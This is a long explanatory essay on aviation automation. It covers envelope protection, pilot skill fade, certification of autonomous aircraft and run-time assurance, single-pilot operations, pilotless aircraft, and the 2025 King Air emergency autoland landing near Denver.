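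Hard limits help most when a pilot needs the best possible performance immediately and has no time to be precise. On an aircraft with hard limits, a frightened pilot who faces a mountain, as the crew did at Cali, can get close to a perfectly flown climb by holding the stick fully back.

Soft limits help when the designers did not foresee the situation. In 1985 a China Airlines 747 rolled over and fell about 30,000 feet toward the Pacific. The crew pulled out at around 5 g, twice the design limit, and landed the damaged aircraft safely. A hard limit of 2.5 g might have made that recovery impossible. But a limit on the bank angle might have prevented the roll, so the case does not clearly favor either design.

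Soft limits have an advantage when a sensor is wrong. With them, the Lufthansa crew near Bilbao could have pulled harder against the protection that was responding to two frozen vanes. Pilots could also pull against MCAS, although it was not a soft limit, but pulling hard did not save the Ethiopian crew. The first Lion Air crew recovered by switching off the electric trim.

Hard limits have another drawback, seen on Flight 447. Pilots get used to an aircraft that won't stall, and then a failure removes that protection. On a conventional aircraft, a pilot who holds altitude as the speed falls has to pull harder and harder, which serves as a warning. In the A330's alternate law, the pilot doesn't need to pull harder, and if thrust is too low, the aircraft can slow down and stall with nobody touching the stick.

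Both soft and hard limits can work if pilots know which rules apply at each moment. Knowing this is easier with soft limits, because the pilot can feel the resistance. Hard limits probably prevent more ordinary mistakes, but the cockpit has to make it very clear when they no longer apply. On Flight 447, the main signs of this were a warning message, a small flag beside the speed scale and amber crosses.

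### Surprise in the simulator

Accident reports can't show how a typical crew would have reacted, because they describe only the crews who crashed. A European research project, MAN4GEN, tried to find out by giving airline crews a series of surprises. *Startle Update* (Rosenkrans, 2015) reports the first results, as presented by Sunjoo Advani, an aerospace engineer and partner in the project.

Apparently 12 crews flew a simulated Boeing 747-400 in Amsterdam, and eight flew a simulated Airbus A320 in Braunschweig, Germany. On approach, the crews knew they had enough fuel to reach one alternative airport and try one landing there. A thunderstorm was moving away from the area. The weather changed suddenly, and every crew broke off the landing.

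A controller gave the pilots a new heading. They dialed it in, but the autopilot's heading function had failed, so they had to switch it off and turn by hand. As soon as they did, a simulated bird strike followed. On the 747, one engine failed and two others surged, meaning the airflow through them repeatedly broke down. Reducing power stopped the surging. On the A320, both engines surged but neither failed completely.

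The researchers had expected the crews to cope easily. Two thirds of the 747 crews followed the procedure for multiple engine failure, although their training called for the engine surge procedure. More than half of them returned to the takeoff runway, where the wind had shifted and would now be behind them. Six of the eight A320 crews also returned to the takeoff runway or the one parallel to it, despite a likely tailwind. Only three of the eight stabilized their engines, and two flew the rest of the way on idle power. Some forgot the landing checklist, but all of the crews landed.

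These results resemble the Muan accident in that the crews often misjudged how much useful power their engines could give, and reacted to the noise instead of finding the power setting that stopped it. But the project had no comparison group that knew the birds were coming, so the results don't separate the effect of surprise from the difficulty of the problem. The article also gives no reaction times.

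In *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events*, Casner, Geven and Williams (2013) tested 18 airline pilots on three emergencies that airlines regularly practise, once in the familiar form and once when the pilots didn't expect them. The pilots responded correctly and much alike in the familiar form, but their responses to the unexpected events were less appropriate and varied widely. They had learned what to do when an instructor started an exercise, but had much less practice in recognizing that an emergency had begun.

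This helps explain Flight 447, whose pilots had practised handling both unreliable airspeed and stalls. It also suggests that varying when and how emergencies appear in the simulator would be an inexpensive way to improve training. MAN4GEN's partners similarly concluded that crews need practice with unusual events. A simulator can't fully reproduce the shock of a real emergency, but it can make pilots diagnose the problem themselves.

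### What fades without practice

Pilots who mostly watch an autopilot might lose manual flying skills, such as holding an altitude and a heading by hand. They might also lose the thinking skills that go with them, such as keeping track of position, planning the next step and noticing that an instrument is wrong.

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested pilots' manual and mental flying skills in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*. They had 16 airline pilots fly routine and unusual scenarios in a Boeing 747-400 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots' handling and instrument scanning were mostly intact, even when they said they rarely practised. They had more frequent and more serious trouble with mental tasks, such as tracking their position without a map display or recognizing a failed instrument. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the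 automation was flying did worse on those tasks.

The study included only 16 pilots and had no measurements from before they began using automation, so it can't prove that automation caused the decline. Its findings do fit the accidents, though. Flying level at 35,000 feet with a few degrees of nose-up pitch is not especially difficult, and the crew of Flight 447 failed mainly at working out what had happened.

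The flight still shows how little hand-flying a long-haul pilot may do. In the six months before the accident, the copilot who was flying had logged 368 hours, including 18 takeoffs and 16 landings. If he flew by hand for five minutes each time, which is a guess, he did so for under three hours in total, less than 1 percent of his flying time. Little or none of that would have been at cruising altitude. The other copilot had not landed an A330 between early March and the outward flight to Rio, which he flew partly to keep his qualification valid.

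### Bainbridge's irony and the accident record

In 1983, the British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying problem in *Ironies of Automation*, a paper mainly about industrial plants. Designers automate a task because they think people are unreliable, then leave people to do the parts they couldn't automate, which are usually the hardest. The operators also have to monitor the machine and take over when it fails, after years in which the machine has done the work they needed to practise.

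In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge argued that operators of automated systems lose more than physical skill. People recall knowledge more easily when they use it often, and an operator who has been controlling a process already knows its current state, while one who has been watching must first work it out. The first operators after automation do well because they learned the job by hand, but later generations may not. Her final irony was that the most successful systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the most spending on training.

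Flight 447 closely fits this argument. The autopilot flew the easy hours, then disconnected at night, in turbulence, near the upper limit of the aircraft's performance. The stall protection was lost at the same time and for the same reason. The copilots had to work out the situation from scratch, and the captain had to begin doing so even later.

In other accidents, more hand-flying practice would probably have done little for the crews, though it might have made the Cali crew quicker to abandon the automation. On Ethiopian 302, the captain could fly, but the automation kept working against him. At Cali and Strasbourg, the automation did what the crews had told it to do and did not suddenly hand over control. In Indiana, the pilot needed to know about a five-second button press more than he needed handling skill.

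Automation has also prevented many errors, although these are harder to count. Fewer controllable aircraft hit the ground after the United States required ground proximity warnings. In Airbus's accident statistics, jets with envelope protection have a much lower rate of fatal loss-of-control accidents than the generation before them. Airbus has an interest in that result, and newer jets have also benefited from better training and weather information, but envelope protection is designed to prevent this kind of accident and probably explains some of the difference.

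Investigators write long reports when a pilot fails to take over, but usually nothing when automatic protection keeps a pilot who pulls too hard from stalling. The protection's role on Flight 1549 is well documented only because the aircraft had already lost both engines. Comparing accident reports alone will therefore make automation look more harmful than it is. Bainbridge's argument implies that the accidents that remain will increasingly involve people who have to take over suddenly from systems they rarely see fail, even if the total number of accidents falls.

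A good handover tells the pilots what has failed and how to fly the aircraft. On Flight 447, a single message saying that the airspeed was unreliable, with the pitch and power to hold, would have given the copilots the information they lacked. The computers had already detected the fault and could have displayed it. More practice would have helped too, but pilots can't rehearse every combination of failures, and a clear message works even for a crew who have never seen the failure.

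## Certifying aircraft that fly themselves

An autopilot may disconnect when its data stop making sense, because a pilot is there to take over. In a 2018 report for NASA, *Considerations in Assuring Safety of Increasingly Autonomous Systems*, Alves, Bhatt and colleagues point out that current methods of showing that avionics are safe rely on this transfer of authority to a human. The maker of an aircraft without pilots needs a safety case that doesn't rely on the transfer, and has to convince a regulator before the aircraft may carry passengers.

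### One failure in a billion hours

US and European regulators limit how often each possible failure of an airliner's systems may occur. The worse the effect, the lower the limit.

| Severity | Typical effect | Highest average rate per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Much more work for the crew, possibly some injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
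| Hazardous | A crew too overloaded to be reliable, or a few deaths or serious injuries | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion |

In addition, no single fault may cause a catastrophic failure, however unlikely that fault is.

The figure of a billion comes from rough arithmetic in the regulators' guidance. Airliners of an earlier generation had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and their systems caused about a tenth of these. The guidance therefore aimed for no more than one such accident in 10 million hours. It assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failures and gave each an equal share of that risk, or one in a billion hours. The 100 was a guess, and an aircraft whose software also does the pilots' work probably has more, so it could meet every target and still crash because of its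 systems more than once in 10 million hours.

Severity also depends on who is on board. On an airliner, losing the autopilot in cruise gives the crew more to do. On an aircraft with no pilot and no backup, the same failure would probably end in a crash, so the limit could tighten from one in 100,000 hours to one in a billion. (Regulators accept a lower reliability from emergency autoland, which normally takes over only when a flight is already in danger.)

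### Why flight tests cannot show it

Suppose a failure occurs at a constant average rate of λ per hour. The chance of seeing none in T hours of testing is

P(no failure) = e^(−λT).

To be 95 percent confident that the true failure rate is below λ per hour, testers need to fly about 3/λ hours without a failure. If the true rate were λ, the chance of getting through that many hours without a failure would be about 5 percent. For a rate of one failure per billion hours, testers would need 3 billion hours, which would take a hundred aircraft flying day and night about 3,400 years.

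Airline service provides far more hours, but still too few. The Airbus A330 and A340 had flown 28 million hours by the time of the investigation into Qantas Flight 72. Even if no aircraft had pitched down, the record would have shown only that the rate was below about one in 9 million hours, a limit roughly a hundred times higher than the target. Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA made this argument about flight software in 1993.

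Manufacturers calculate a system's failure rate from the failure rates of its parts, which take far fewer hours to measure. If each of two independent computers fails once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours.

### What the calculation leaves out

This method suits parts that crack, overheat or wear out. Software does none of these things, and regulators require a strict development process for it rather than a failure rate, usually under the industry standard DO-178C. For software that could cause a catastrophe, engineers must trace the code to written requirements and test every condition that affects a decision.

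The process can show that the code meets its requirements, but the requirements may be wrong. MCAS lowered the nose of the 737 MAX much as Boeing had specified. The process also depends on the severity rating, so if a manufacturer underrates the severity of a failure, the software that could cause it gets less scrutiny.

Certifying aircraft for situations that nobody foresaw is even harder. Atkins wanted regulators to give mathematical proofs more weight than simulation when judging autonomous aircraft, but only for problems that designers have envisioned. She called her landing planner for Flight 1549 "provably correct". A proof can cover the planner's geometry, but not the assumption that an A320 with its flaps retracted can turn at 160 knots. Simulation has a similar limit. In a NASA presentation, *(Autonomous) Intelligent Contingency Management*, Gregory (2025) notes that testers cannot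 try unusual cases that the simulation's designers left out.

The usual answer has been to keep a human in the loop. Atkins doubted that this would work for remote operators, who have little contact with the aircraft. She argued that fully autonomous systems should instead have to match or exceed human abilities, and admitted that measuring those abilities would be difficult. Simulator studies such as Casner's can compare pilots with software, but again only on failures that somebody has thought of.

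### Backups that fail in different ways

The calculation for two computers assumed that they fail independently. If one failure in 1,000 has a cause that disables both, they will fail together about once in 100 million hours, ten times the target rate. To meet the target, shared causes must account for no more than one failure in 10,000.

Manufacturers build backup flight computers differently from the primary ones. On the A320, three computers of another design back up the two elevator and aileron computers, one of which malfunctioned on a JetBlue flight in 2025. The backups have a different processor, and separate teams wrote their software. Each flight computer on the Boeing 777 contains three different processors.

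Different teams can still make the same mistakes. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers independently write the same program and ran each version on a million test cases. The versions failed on the same cases far more often than expected by chance, probably because some parts of the problem were hard for everyone. Dissimilar computers also don't protect against a wrong requirement, since every version is written to meet it.

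### Run-time assurance

Another approach, run-time assurance, leaves the complex software unproven but restricts what it can do. A simple, verified monitor checks the complex controller and switches to a safe backup when the aircraft is about to break a limit. Regulators then need strong evidence only for the monitor, the backup and the switch.

The switch to the backup has to happen early enough for the backup to work. The monitor predicts where the aircraft will be at the next check and calculates whether the backup could still keep it within limits from there. If so, the complex controller stays in control. If not, the backup takes over immediately, because the next check would be too late.

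Take a limit on height above flat ground, with a pull-up as the backup. An aircraft descending at speed v loses

vt + v² / (2a)

before it levels off, where t is the delay before the pull-up begins, including the time between checks, and a is the upward acceleration. With a one-second delay and an acceleration of half a g, an aircraft descending at 1,500 feet per minute needs about 45 feet. At 6,000 feet per minute it needs about 410 feet. The monitor switches when the remaining height falls to this figure plus a safety margin. It should return control only once the aircraft has regained a good deal more height, or the two controllers will keep trading places.

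The rule depends on the monitor's sensors, and a false reading can take control from a controller that is working properly, much as the false parachute signal did in Indiana. The monitor must also account for what the backup can still do. A pull-up calculated for a healthy aircraft may fail after a bird strike, when the engines cannot replace the speed it uses up. A monitor that counted only runways as safe outcomes would have had nothing to switch to once Flight 1549 was too low to reach a runway.

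### The F-16's last-moment pull-up

The best-known system of this kind in service is the automatic ground-collision avoidance system on the US Air Force's F-16 fighters, introduced in 2014. Its computer repeatedly calculates the path the jet would follow if it rolled upright and pulled up at about 5 g, and compares that path with a stored terrain map. When the path is about to touch a buffer above the ground, the system flies the maneuver and then returns control to the pilot, who can also override it.

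The system's designers put avoiding harm first, staying out of the pilot's way second and preventing collisions third. They chose this order because fighter pilots often fly low on purpose and would switch off a system that kept interrupting them. A conscious pilot who has seen the ground will almost always pull up earlier than the computer would. Waiting until the last moment therefore keeps false activations very rare, and an activation is strong evidence of a real emergency.

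In 2016 the Air Force released a recording of a student pilot who had passed out in a hard turn. The jet was diving at more than 600 knots, and the instructor was shouting over the radio for the student to recover, when the automatic ground collision avoidance system pulled the jet out of the dive. By the early 2020s the system had saved more than ten pilots, and the total is probably higher now.

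An airliner version would have to trigger earlier, because airliners pull up less sharply and roll more slowly than the fighter. Their usual limit is 2.5 g, which leaves 1.5 g for changing the flight path, compared with 4 g in the fighter's pull-up, so the v²/(2a) part of the height loss is about 2.7 times as large. Triggering earlier would probably cause more false activations during normal approaches to airports among mountains.

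### When a component learns from data

Programmers write conventional software as rules. In machine learning, a computer adjusts a model, often a neural network, until its outputs fit a large set of examples. The method suits tasks that are hard to write as rules, such as recognizing a runway in a camera image.

Neural networks also undermine the usual evidence for certifying software. Their code is mostly multiplication and addition, and a single test can run nearly all of it. Their behavior depends on thousands or millions of numbers set during training, and engineers cannot trace any one of them to a requirement. According to Military Aerospace's *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation*, regulators therefore have to assess the training data and the validation methods as well as the software. Developers also have to find the conditions in which the model becomes unreliable.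 These are likely to include emergencies, since there are few recordings of events such as double bird strikes to use for training.

Researchers can sometimes prove that a neural network follows a safety rule. In 2017, a team at Stanford University examined small networks trained to reproduce a table of collision-avoidance advice for drones. They proved that the networks followed several safety rules for every input in a given range, and found an input that made a network break another rule. These networks had only a few inputs, such as the distance and speed of the other aircraft. A network that reads camera images has thousands or millions of inputs, and it is hard to describe every unsafe image.

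Run-time assurance avoids some of this difficulty because the learned part does not have to be perfect. Gregory described pairing a machine-learning controller with a safety controller. In one simulated example, a basic controller hit an obstacle from eight of ten random starting points because its model of the vehicle was uncertain. An adaptive safety layer kept the vehicle clear of the obstacle but made it cautious, and learning then improved its performance while keeping it safe. The guarantee holds only while the real uncertainty stays within the assumed bounds, and serious damage could push it outside them.

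### Rules for AI in Europe and the United States

In November 2025 EASA published its first proposed rules for AI, which it presents as aviation's response to the European Union's AI Act. The rules cover systems that assist people or work alongside them. Public comments closed in March 2026, and the proposal was still awaiting EASA's responses in September, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026).

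In June 2026 EASA also released a new version of its concept paper on AI, which is guidance rather than law. It adds what EASA calls advanced automation, including operations in which the human is "either remotely present, or not present". It also covers reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error. A second proposal will apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation. Unmanned Airspace reported that EASA planned to release it in 2026, but it had not appeared by September.

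The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety separates models whose behavior is fixed after training from models that keep learning in service, and favors starting with low-risk uses. It does not set certification rules, and the FAA does not appear to have proposed any specifically for AI since. For now, a US applicant has to agree with the agency case by case on what evidence is enough for certification.

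Neither regulator has finished rules that would allow machine-learning software to fly passengers through an emergency unsupervised. Current cockpit products are designed to do less. Kairós, whose decision aid was a finalist in an EASA competition in September, says its software helps a crew compare options and leaves the decision to the pilot.

### One pilot at the controls

Manufacturers have proposed leaving one pilot alone for part of the flight, as a step short of removing both. On long routes, airlines now carry extra pilots so that some can sleep while two stay at the controls. In extended minimum-crew operations, two pilots would fly the takeoff and landing together and take turns alone in cruise. The manufacturers argue that existing cockpit automation, with new systems, procedures and training, would make this as safe as flying with two.

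*Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025), a study commissioned by EASA and led by the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre, combined earlier research, industry interviews, a large survey of European pilots and two simulator experiments. One experiment tested sleep and fatigue in an A320 simulator, and the other tested system failures in an A350 simulator. The researchers described how two pilots handle a flight, then worked through about 25 situations with one pilot resting, from a routine handover to a hijacking. In the concept they tested, a pilot was alone for up to two and a half hours, including the time the other needed to wake up.

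Fatigue was a serious problem in the A320 experiment, where 80 percent of crews reported high fatigue during the solo period and several pilots thought they had briefly fallen asleep. The sleeping pilot is also a slow backup, because earlier research shows that a person's thinking can stay impaired for up to 35 minutes after waking. The Air France 447 emergency lasted less than four and a half minutes. Most participants in the failure experiment found it hard to follow a rule that kept the woken pilot out of decisions for a set time.

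Loss of cabin pressure leaves even less time. The resting pilot might have only 15 seconds to wake up, understand what was happening and put on a mask.

The solo pilot might also become incapacitated. In a 1971 simulation, pilots took 90 seconds on average to notice that a colleague was subtly incapacitated. The researchers found no instrument that could match a copilot, who can see sweating or closing eyes and ask a question. Cabin crew could check on the pilot every 15 minutes, but cargo flights often have no cabin crew.

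The study estimates the probability of sudden, complete incapacitation among pilots aged 55 to 65 at about one in a million, presumably per flight hour. If crashes after incapacitation must occur less than once in a billion hours, the automation that keeps the aircraft safe until the other pilot arrives can fail at most once in 1,000 such events. Manufacturers could plausibly meet this target, which is easier than one in a billion, in steady cruise. It would be harder to meet if the incapacitated pilot slumped onto the controls or a system failed at the same time.

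The researchers also worried about losing cross-checking, in which each pilot checks the other's actions. One solo pilot dealing with a medical emergency chose the wrong diversion airport, and the mistake was noticed only after the colleague returned. Software could do some of this checking for predictable tasks, but the researchers had found no solution that covered everything. Toilet breaks were also a problem, because healthy pilots go a little more than two hours between visits on average and the solo pilot could not leave the seat.

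Crews handled an engine fire as well after an interrupted solo period as after normal flight. This is weak evidence that a sleeping colleague is an adequate backup, because the study had few participants and the resting pilot was already awake and in the cockpit when the fire began.

The researchers concluded that there was currently not enough evidence to show that the concept was as safe as flying with two pilots. The manufacturers had not given them details of the new cockpit systems that were supposed to make it so. EASA responded by focusing its rulemaking on testing such systems in cockpits that still have two pilots. According to AFM.aero's *European Regulator Rules Out Single-Pilot Airline Operations Amid Safety Concerns* (2025), the agency called flying the whole way with one pilot "not foreseeable in the next decade".

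### The manufacturers and the unions

Airbus accepted the conclusions and told AFM.aero that "pilots will remain at the heart of operations". The manufacturers' case still has some merit, because a planned sleep in a bunk is better than a nap in the seat, and a drowsiness warning system would also help crews of two. The financial case is less clear. Rutten and colleagues expected little economic benefit unless regulators also changed the limits on how long crews may fly.

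Pilot unions regard smaller crews as unsafe. In a paper for the International Civil Aviation Organization, IFALPA, the international pilots' federation, argued that automation can make two pilots safer but cannot replace one of them. The European Cockpit Association called the study a "reality check" and warned that the motives for smaller crews remained. In *Safety Starts With 2*, the International Transport Workers' Federation (ITF) calls reduced crews "cost-cutting sold as innovation" and wants at least two pilots at every stage of flight.

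Unions want to protect jobs and manufacturers want to sell aircraft, so neither is neutral. The unions' most useful evidence is about fatigue. According to AVweb's *Survey Finds Widespread Fatigue Among European Airline Pilots* (2026), 76.8 percent of 7,200 pilots reported at least one microsleep while operating an aircraft in the previous four weeks. The European Cockpit Association published the survey, and tired pilots may have been more likely to answer it. Manufacturers could cite the same figure, since it suggests that today's crews need better rest. But when one pilot in a crew of two dozes off, the other is usually there to notice.

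In September 2026 the FAA also tightened its rules for small jets by ending a 40-year exemption that had let one pilot fly Cessna Citation 500-series jets certified under the airliner standard. The change affects about 1,250 aircraft (Comoglio, 2026, *FAA Rescinds Single-Pilot Exemption for Cessna Citation 500*).

### Pilotless aircraft in late 2026

Airliners still need two pilots, but some smaller aircraft already fly with no pilot at the controls. The table shows who would handle an emergency on four of them.

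| Aircraft | Use in 2026 | Who takes over in an emergency | If the data link fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joby's Cessna Caravan | Test flights across the US | A safety pilot on board, with a supervising pilot on the ground | The safety pilot can fly |
| Reliable Robotics' Cessna Caravan | Cargo demonstration in New Mexico | A remote pilot, through the onboard software | The software must continue alone, unless a safety pilot is aboard |
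| Elroy Air's cargo aircraft | Demonstration in Louisiana | A remote pilot | The software must continue alone |
| EHang EH216-S | Passenger flights in China | The software, under supervision from the ground; passengers have no flight controls | The software must continue alone |

Joby's converted Caravan, a single-engine turboprop, flew 3,199 miles in stages over a month without control inputs from its safety pilot, according to *Joby Flies Autonomous Caravan Coast-to-Coast* (Ryan, 2026). Case's *'First' trans-USA autonomous flight* describes the aircraft taxiing, taking off, avoiding storms and landing by itself, while a pilot on the ground could change the route and spoke to controllers over the aircraft's radios. At times that pilot was more than 2,300 miles away.

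Joby says the system has flown about 800 automated hours. Even if nothing had gone wrong, the earlier arithmetic would show only that the rate of serious failures is below about one per 270 hours. The trip is good evidence that the software can handle ordinary flying, but it provides little evidence about emergencies, where the safety pilot would have taken over.

Reliable Robotics is closer to flying without a safety pilot. It flew a Caravan with nobody on board in 2023, and in October 2026 it demonstrated a remotely supervised cargo flight at Albuquerque, according to AVweb. The FAA did not say whether a safety pilot was aboard. The company plans cargo flights to Santa Fe and to Durango, Colorado, under a federal program meant to collect data for future certification. The same program includes Elroy Air's demonstration, which *FAA Completes First Remotely Piloted eVTOL Cargo Flight* (AirPro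 News, 2026) describes as its first remotely piloted hybrid-electric cargo flight.

China has gone furthest toward carrying passengers in pilotless aircraft. EHang's two-seat EH216-S takes off vertically on 16 rotors and follows pre-programmed routes. China's regulator has certified the aircraft and its production, and in 2025 it gave EHang's joint venture in Hefei a certificate to operate pilotless passenger flights. EHang had completed more than 5,000 such flights in the city by September 2026, according to 闫's *Anhui looks to commercialize passenger eVTOL* (2026). The business is still in a commercial trial phase, starting with sightseeing. In November the aircraft flew a passenger 380 meters along a runway in its first passenger demonstration in Japan's Yamanashi Prefecture, according to Africanews' *Japan* (2026).

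Five thousand flights without an accident would show only that the accident rate is below about one in 1,700 flights, which is far from airline standards. But the short, fixed routes make emergencies simpler, because engineers can survey every place where the aircraft might have to land, and the computer never has to choose among airports it has not seen. EHang says the aircraft can keep flying after some rotors fail. Spare rotors help only if the control software can adapt. In Gregory's simulation of an eight-rotor aircraft, losing two rotors in cruise made the aircraft unstable until an adaptive controller compensated.

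EHang, Reliable and Elroy Air have made little public about what their aircraft do when the data link fails. Large drones that lose their link commonly follow a stored route to a holding point or landing site, while the transponder sends a code to alert controllers. This works only if the stored plan is sound and the software follows it. Atkins cited a Navy Fire Scout helicopter drone that lost its link in 2010 and flew close to restricted airspace around Washington.

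A single failure can cause both an emergency and a lost data link, though most plans treat them as separate events. The Jeju Air jet at Muan probably lost electrical power seconds after its bird strike, and a pilotless aircraft in the same state could lose its link just as the remote pilot was working out which engine to keep running. Separate batteries for the radio and a second link on a different network would help. The software would still have to find a place to land and get there without help if the aircraft was low over a city or an impact had broken its antennas.

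## When pilots and passengers should trust the automation

On December 20, 2025, a Beechcraft King Air B200, a twin-engine turboprop, took off from Aspen, Colorado, with two pilots and no passengers. As it climbed through 23,000 feet, the cabin suddenly lost pressure. The pilots put on their oxygen masks, and the aircraft's emergency systems took over and landed it near Denver. This was the first time emergency autoland had completed a landing outside testing. Garmin had designed the system for emergencies in which the pilot cannot fly, but both of these pilots were still able to.

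The crew had several chances to stop the automation. As on the Cirrus jet, autoland by default engages only when the emergency descent reaches 15,000 feet, according to *Garmin Emergency Autoland* (2024), a UK Civil Aviation Authority notice to pilots and controllers. At an assumed 4,000 feet per minute, the crew would have had about two minutes to cancel the descent before autoland engaged, and they could still have cancelled autoland afterwards.

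Autoland chose Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport, the crew's planned destination, according to AvBrief's *Autoland Crew ‘Consciously’ Let System Take Over*. AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* (2025) transcribes a broadcast that put the aircraft two miles south of the airport and 19 minutes from landing. The flight lasted 36 minutes, so if the transcript is right, the crew spent about half of it close to their destination with time to consider taking over.

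They did have trouble with the radio. AvBrief's *So Who's Really in Charge Here?* reports that the system kept them on the emergency frequency, and that another pilot in the area told them they would have to cancel autoland to change it. The automated voice kept announcing "pilot incapacitation". The tower controller thought the King Air had no working radio, cleared it to land on any runway and stopped other landings. Emergency crews met the plane and found that nobody needed treatment.

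### A good bet when nobody can fly

Autoland goes back to a 1999 accident in which a Learjet carrying the golfer Payne Stewart lost cabin pressure and flew on for nearly four hours with an unresponsive crew before crashing and killing all six people on board. Phil Straub, who runs Garmin's aviation division, told The Air Current that Garmin and the regulators had treated the loss of the crew as a "post-catastrophic" event, after which almost anything that might land the aircraft would be an improvement.

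Airliners have landed themselves in fog for decades. The standards for their automatic landing systems require double or triple sets of autopilots, radar altimeters and navigation equipment. Garmin argued that the same standards would put autoland out of reach of small aircraft, and the FAA and EASA largely agreed to relax them for a system that works only in emergencies. Neither Garmin nor the FAA would say which requirements were relaxed, so outsiders cannot tell how reliable the system is supposed to be.

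A made-up example shows why this was a sensible trade. Suppose that autoland crashes the aircraft once in 1,000 uses, and that 90 percent of flights with no able pilot would crash without it. (Passengers occasionally manage to land. AIN's *NTSB* (2026) reports that one did so in a King Air C90A in 2024 after the pilot's fatal cardiac arrest.) In 10,000 such emergencies, autoland would cut crashes from 9,000 to 10. Making it ten times as reliable would prevent nine more. But if the extra cost halved the number of aircraft that carried it, 5,000 of those emergencies would happen without autoland, and about 4,500 of them would end in a crash.

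With able pilots on board, the alternative to autoland is much better, so the same system may be a poor choice. Let *a* be the chance that autoland would crash the aircraft if nobody intervened, *q* the chance that the pilots would crash it flying by themselves, and *c* the share of autoland's failures that pilots watching it would catch and correct in time. Leaving autoland on is safer only if

*a*(1 − *c*) < *q*.

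The table keeps *a* at one in 1,000 and assumes that watching pilots catch half of the failures. All the figures are illustrative.

| Situation | Crashes per 10,000 emergencies without autoland | Crashes per 10,000 emergencies with autoland |
|---|---|---|
| No able pilot | 9,000 | 10 |
| Two able pilots, good weather | 1 | 5 |
| Two able pilots in cloud, with ice and mountains | 20 | 5 |

In good weather, leaving autoland on would be safer only if the pilots caught more than 90 percent of its failures. In the third row, it would be safer even if they caught none. So whether the Denver crew chose well depends on how hard the aircraft was to fly that day and how well two people can supervise a system they have probably never used.

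Supervising Autoland is not easy. It cannot perform a go-around, so if a vehicle is on the runway, somebody has to notice and take over close to the ground. The Air Current reports that the King Air's flight manual supplement does not mention this limitation, though the UK Civil Aviation Authority does. The authority's notice adds that newer software avoids runways that official notices clearly list as closed, but not every aircraft has it. Sources disagree about whether Autoland follows instructions from the collision-avoidance equipment. IFATCA's *Air Traffic Management Considerations for Aircraft Autonomous Emergency Systems* (2026) says it does, while the Civil Aviation Authority warns that it will not. The authority is more likely to be right, since IFATCA took its account from a magazine article.

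Taking over also has risks. The *Pilot's Operating Handbook* (2019) for the Daher TBM 940, a single-engine turboprop with the same system under another name, warns that cancelling it erases the original flight plan. The wheels and flaps may also no longer match their lever positions. A pilot has time to sort this out at cruising height but not at 300 feet.

### Should the crew have switched it off?

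The operator, Buffalo River Aviation, said its pilots left the system on because they were in cloud, over mountains and in icing conditions, and did not know why the cabin had lost pressure. They also could not take back the radio without turning off the autoland. They watched the system throughout and were ready to take over if it malfunctioned.

People short of oxygen often feel fine while their judgment fails, and a mask can leak. A pilot who has just lost cabin pressure at 23,000 feet is therefore not the best judge of his or her own fitness to fly. This is another reason to leave a working automated system engaged, although two pilots can also check each other.

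In *He Says, She Says* (Casey and Casey), published in King Air magazine, a married couple, both flight instructors, disagree about the decision. Joe Casey argues that the crew should have flown the aircraft themselves. He has run thousands of pressure-loss exercises, and in his experience the pilots who do best put on the mask, take hold of the controls and start down before they bring in the automation. Those who do worst reach for buttons first and often press the wrong ones. He thinks the flight would have ended safely without autoland, so he does not count it as a rescue, and he worries that other pilots will learn to press buttons instead of flying.

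Deanna Casey thinks the crew made an acceptable decision, though not the only acceptable one. They had information nobody else had, and they used a system that was already running and working. She says she would probably have switched it off herself, and expects pilots will be trained to do the same, because a pilot in control can choose the runway and explain the situation to controllers.

The operator's reasons for leaving autoland on are strong for the first few minutes and weaker for the last ten. Once the aircraft had descended to breathable air near Denver, the pressure loss was no longer dangerous, the mountains were mostly behind it, and the tower was reporting a wind of only 6 knots. The crew could have cancelled autoland then, with time to set up the aircraft and explain their situation to the tower by radio. Instead, they accepted a landing that the system could not break off,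 and the airport had to stop other traffic for them. Icing and the unexplained fault may still have worried them, and neither pilot had spoken publicly when these accounts appeared. The crew were right to leave autoland on at first, and keeping it on for the landing was defensible, though I would not teach it.

### Who answers for the landing

Under US rules, the pilot in command is directly responsible for the aircraft and has the final say over how to fly it. The Air Current judges that the pilots would almost certainly have been blamed if the King Air had crashed. Anna Dietrich, a consultant on certifying automated aircraft, told the publication that software can perform a task but only a person, or an organization of people, can answer for the result.

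The manual supplement limits autoland to emergencies caused by pilot incapacitation. The FAA told The Air Current that a partially incapacitated pilot may also use it. The operator relied on a broader rule that lets a pilot in command deviate from any regulation to the extent an emergency requires. The dispute is over whether this emergency required an automatic landing. Joe Casey, who would have flown the aircraft himself, knows of no rule the pilots broke and hopes the FAA leaves them alone. The FAA said it was investigating.

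It would be unfair to hold the pilots responsible for limits nobody had told them about. The supplement doesn't mention that autoland has no go-around, and it covers only faults that appear before departure or after an unintended activation. The Air Current could not establish that any operator had formal training for pilots who are awake while autoland flies. Garmin and the FAA are responsible for those gaps. When the pilot is unconscious and a passenger presses the button, nobody on board can reasonably be held responsible for the landing, so the responsibility falls on the companies that built the system and the regulators who approved it.

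Reliable Robotics intends to keep a remote pilot fully accountable for its cargo aircraft. Its vice president Brandon Suarez told The Air Current that the company is therefore asking what information and control a person needs to be fairly held accountable. That is the right test, and a remote pilot whose data link has failed would not have enough of either to meet it.

Controllers receive no standard message telling them that an aircraft is flying itself, and IFATCA wants them to get as much warning as they would from a crew. A European research project led by Airbus has discussed a separate transponder code for incapacitated pilots. At Denver, an automatic code like this would have misinformed the controller just as the automated voice did, unless the crew could correct it.

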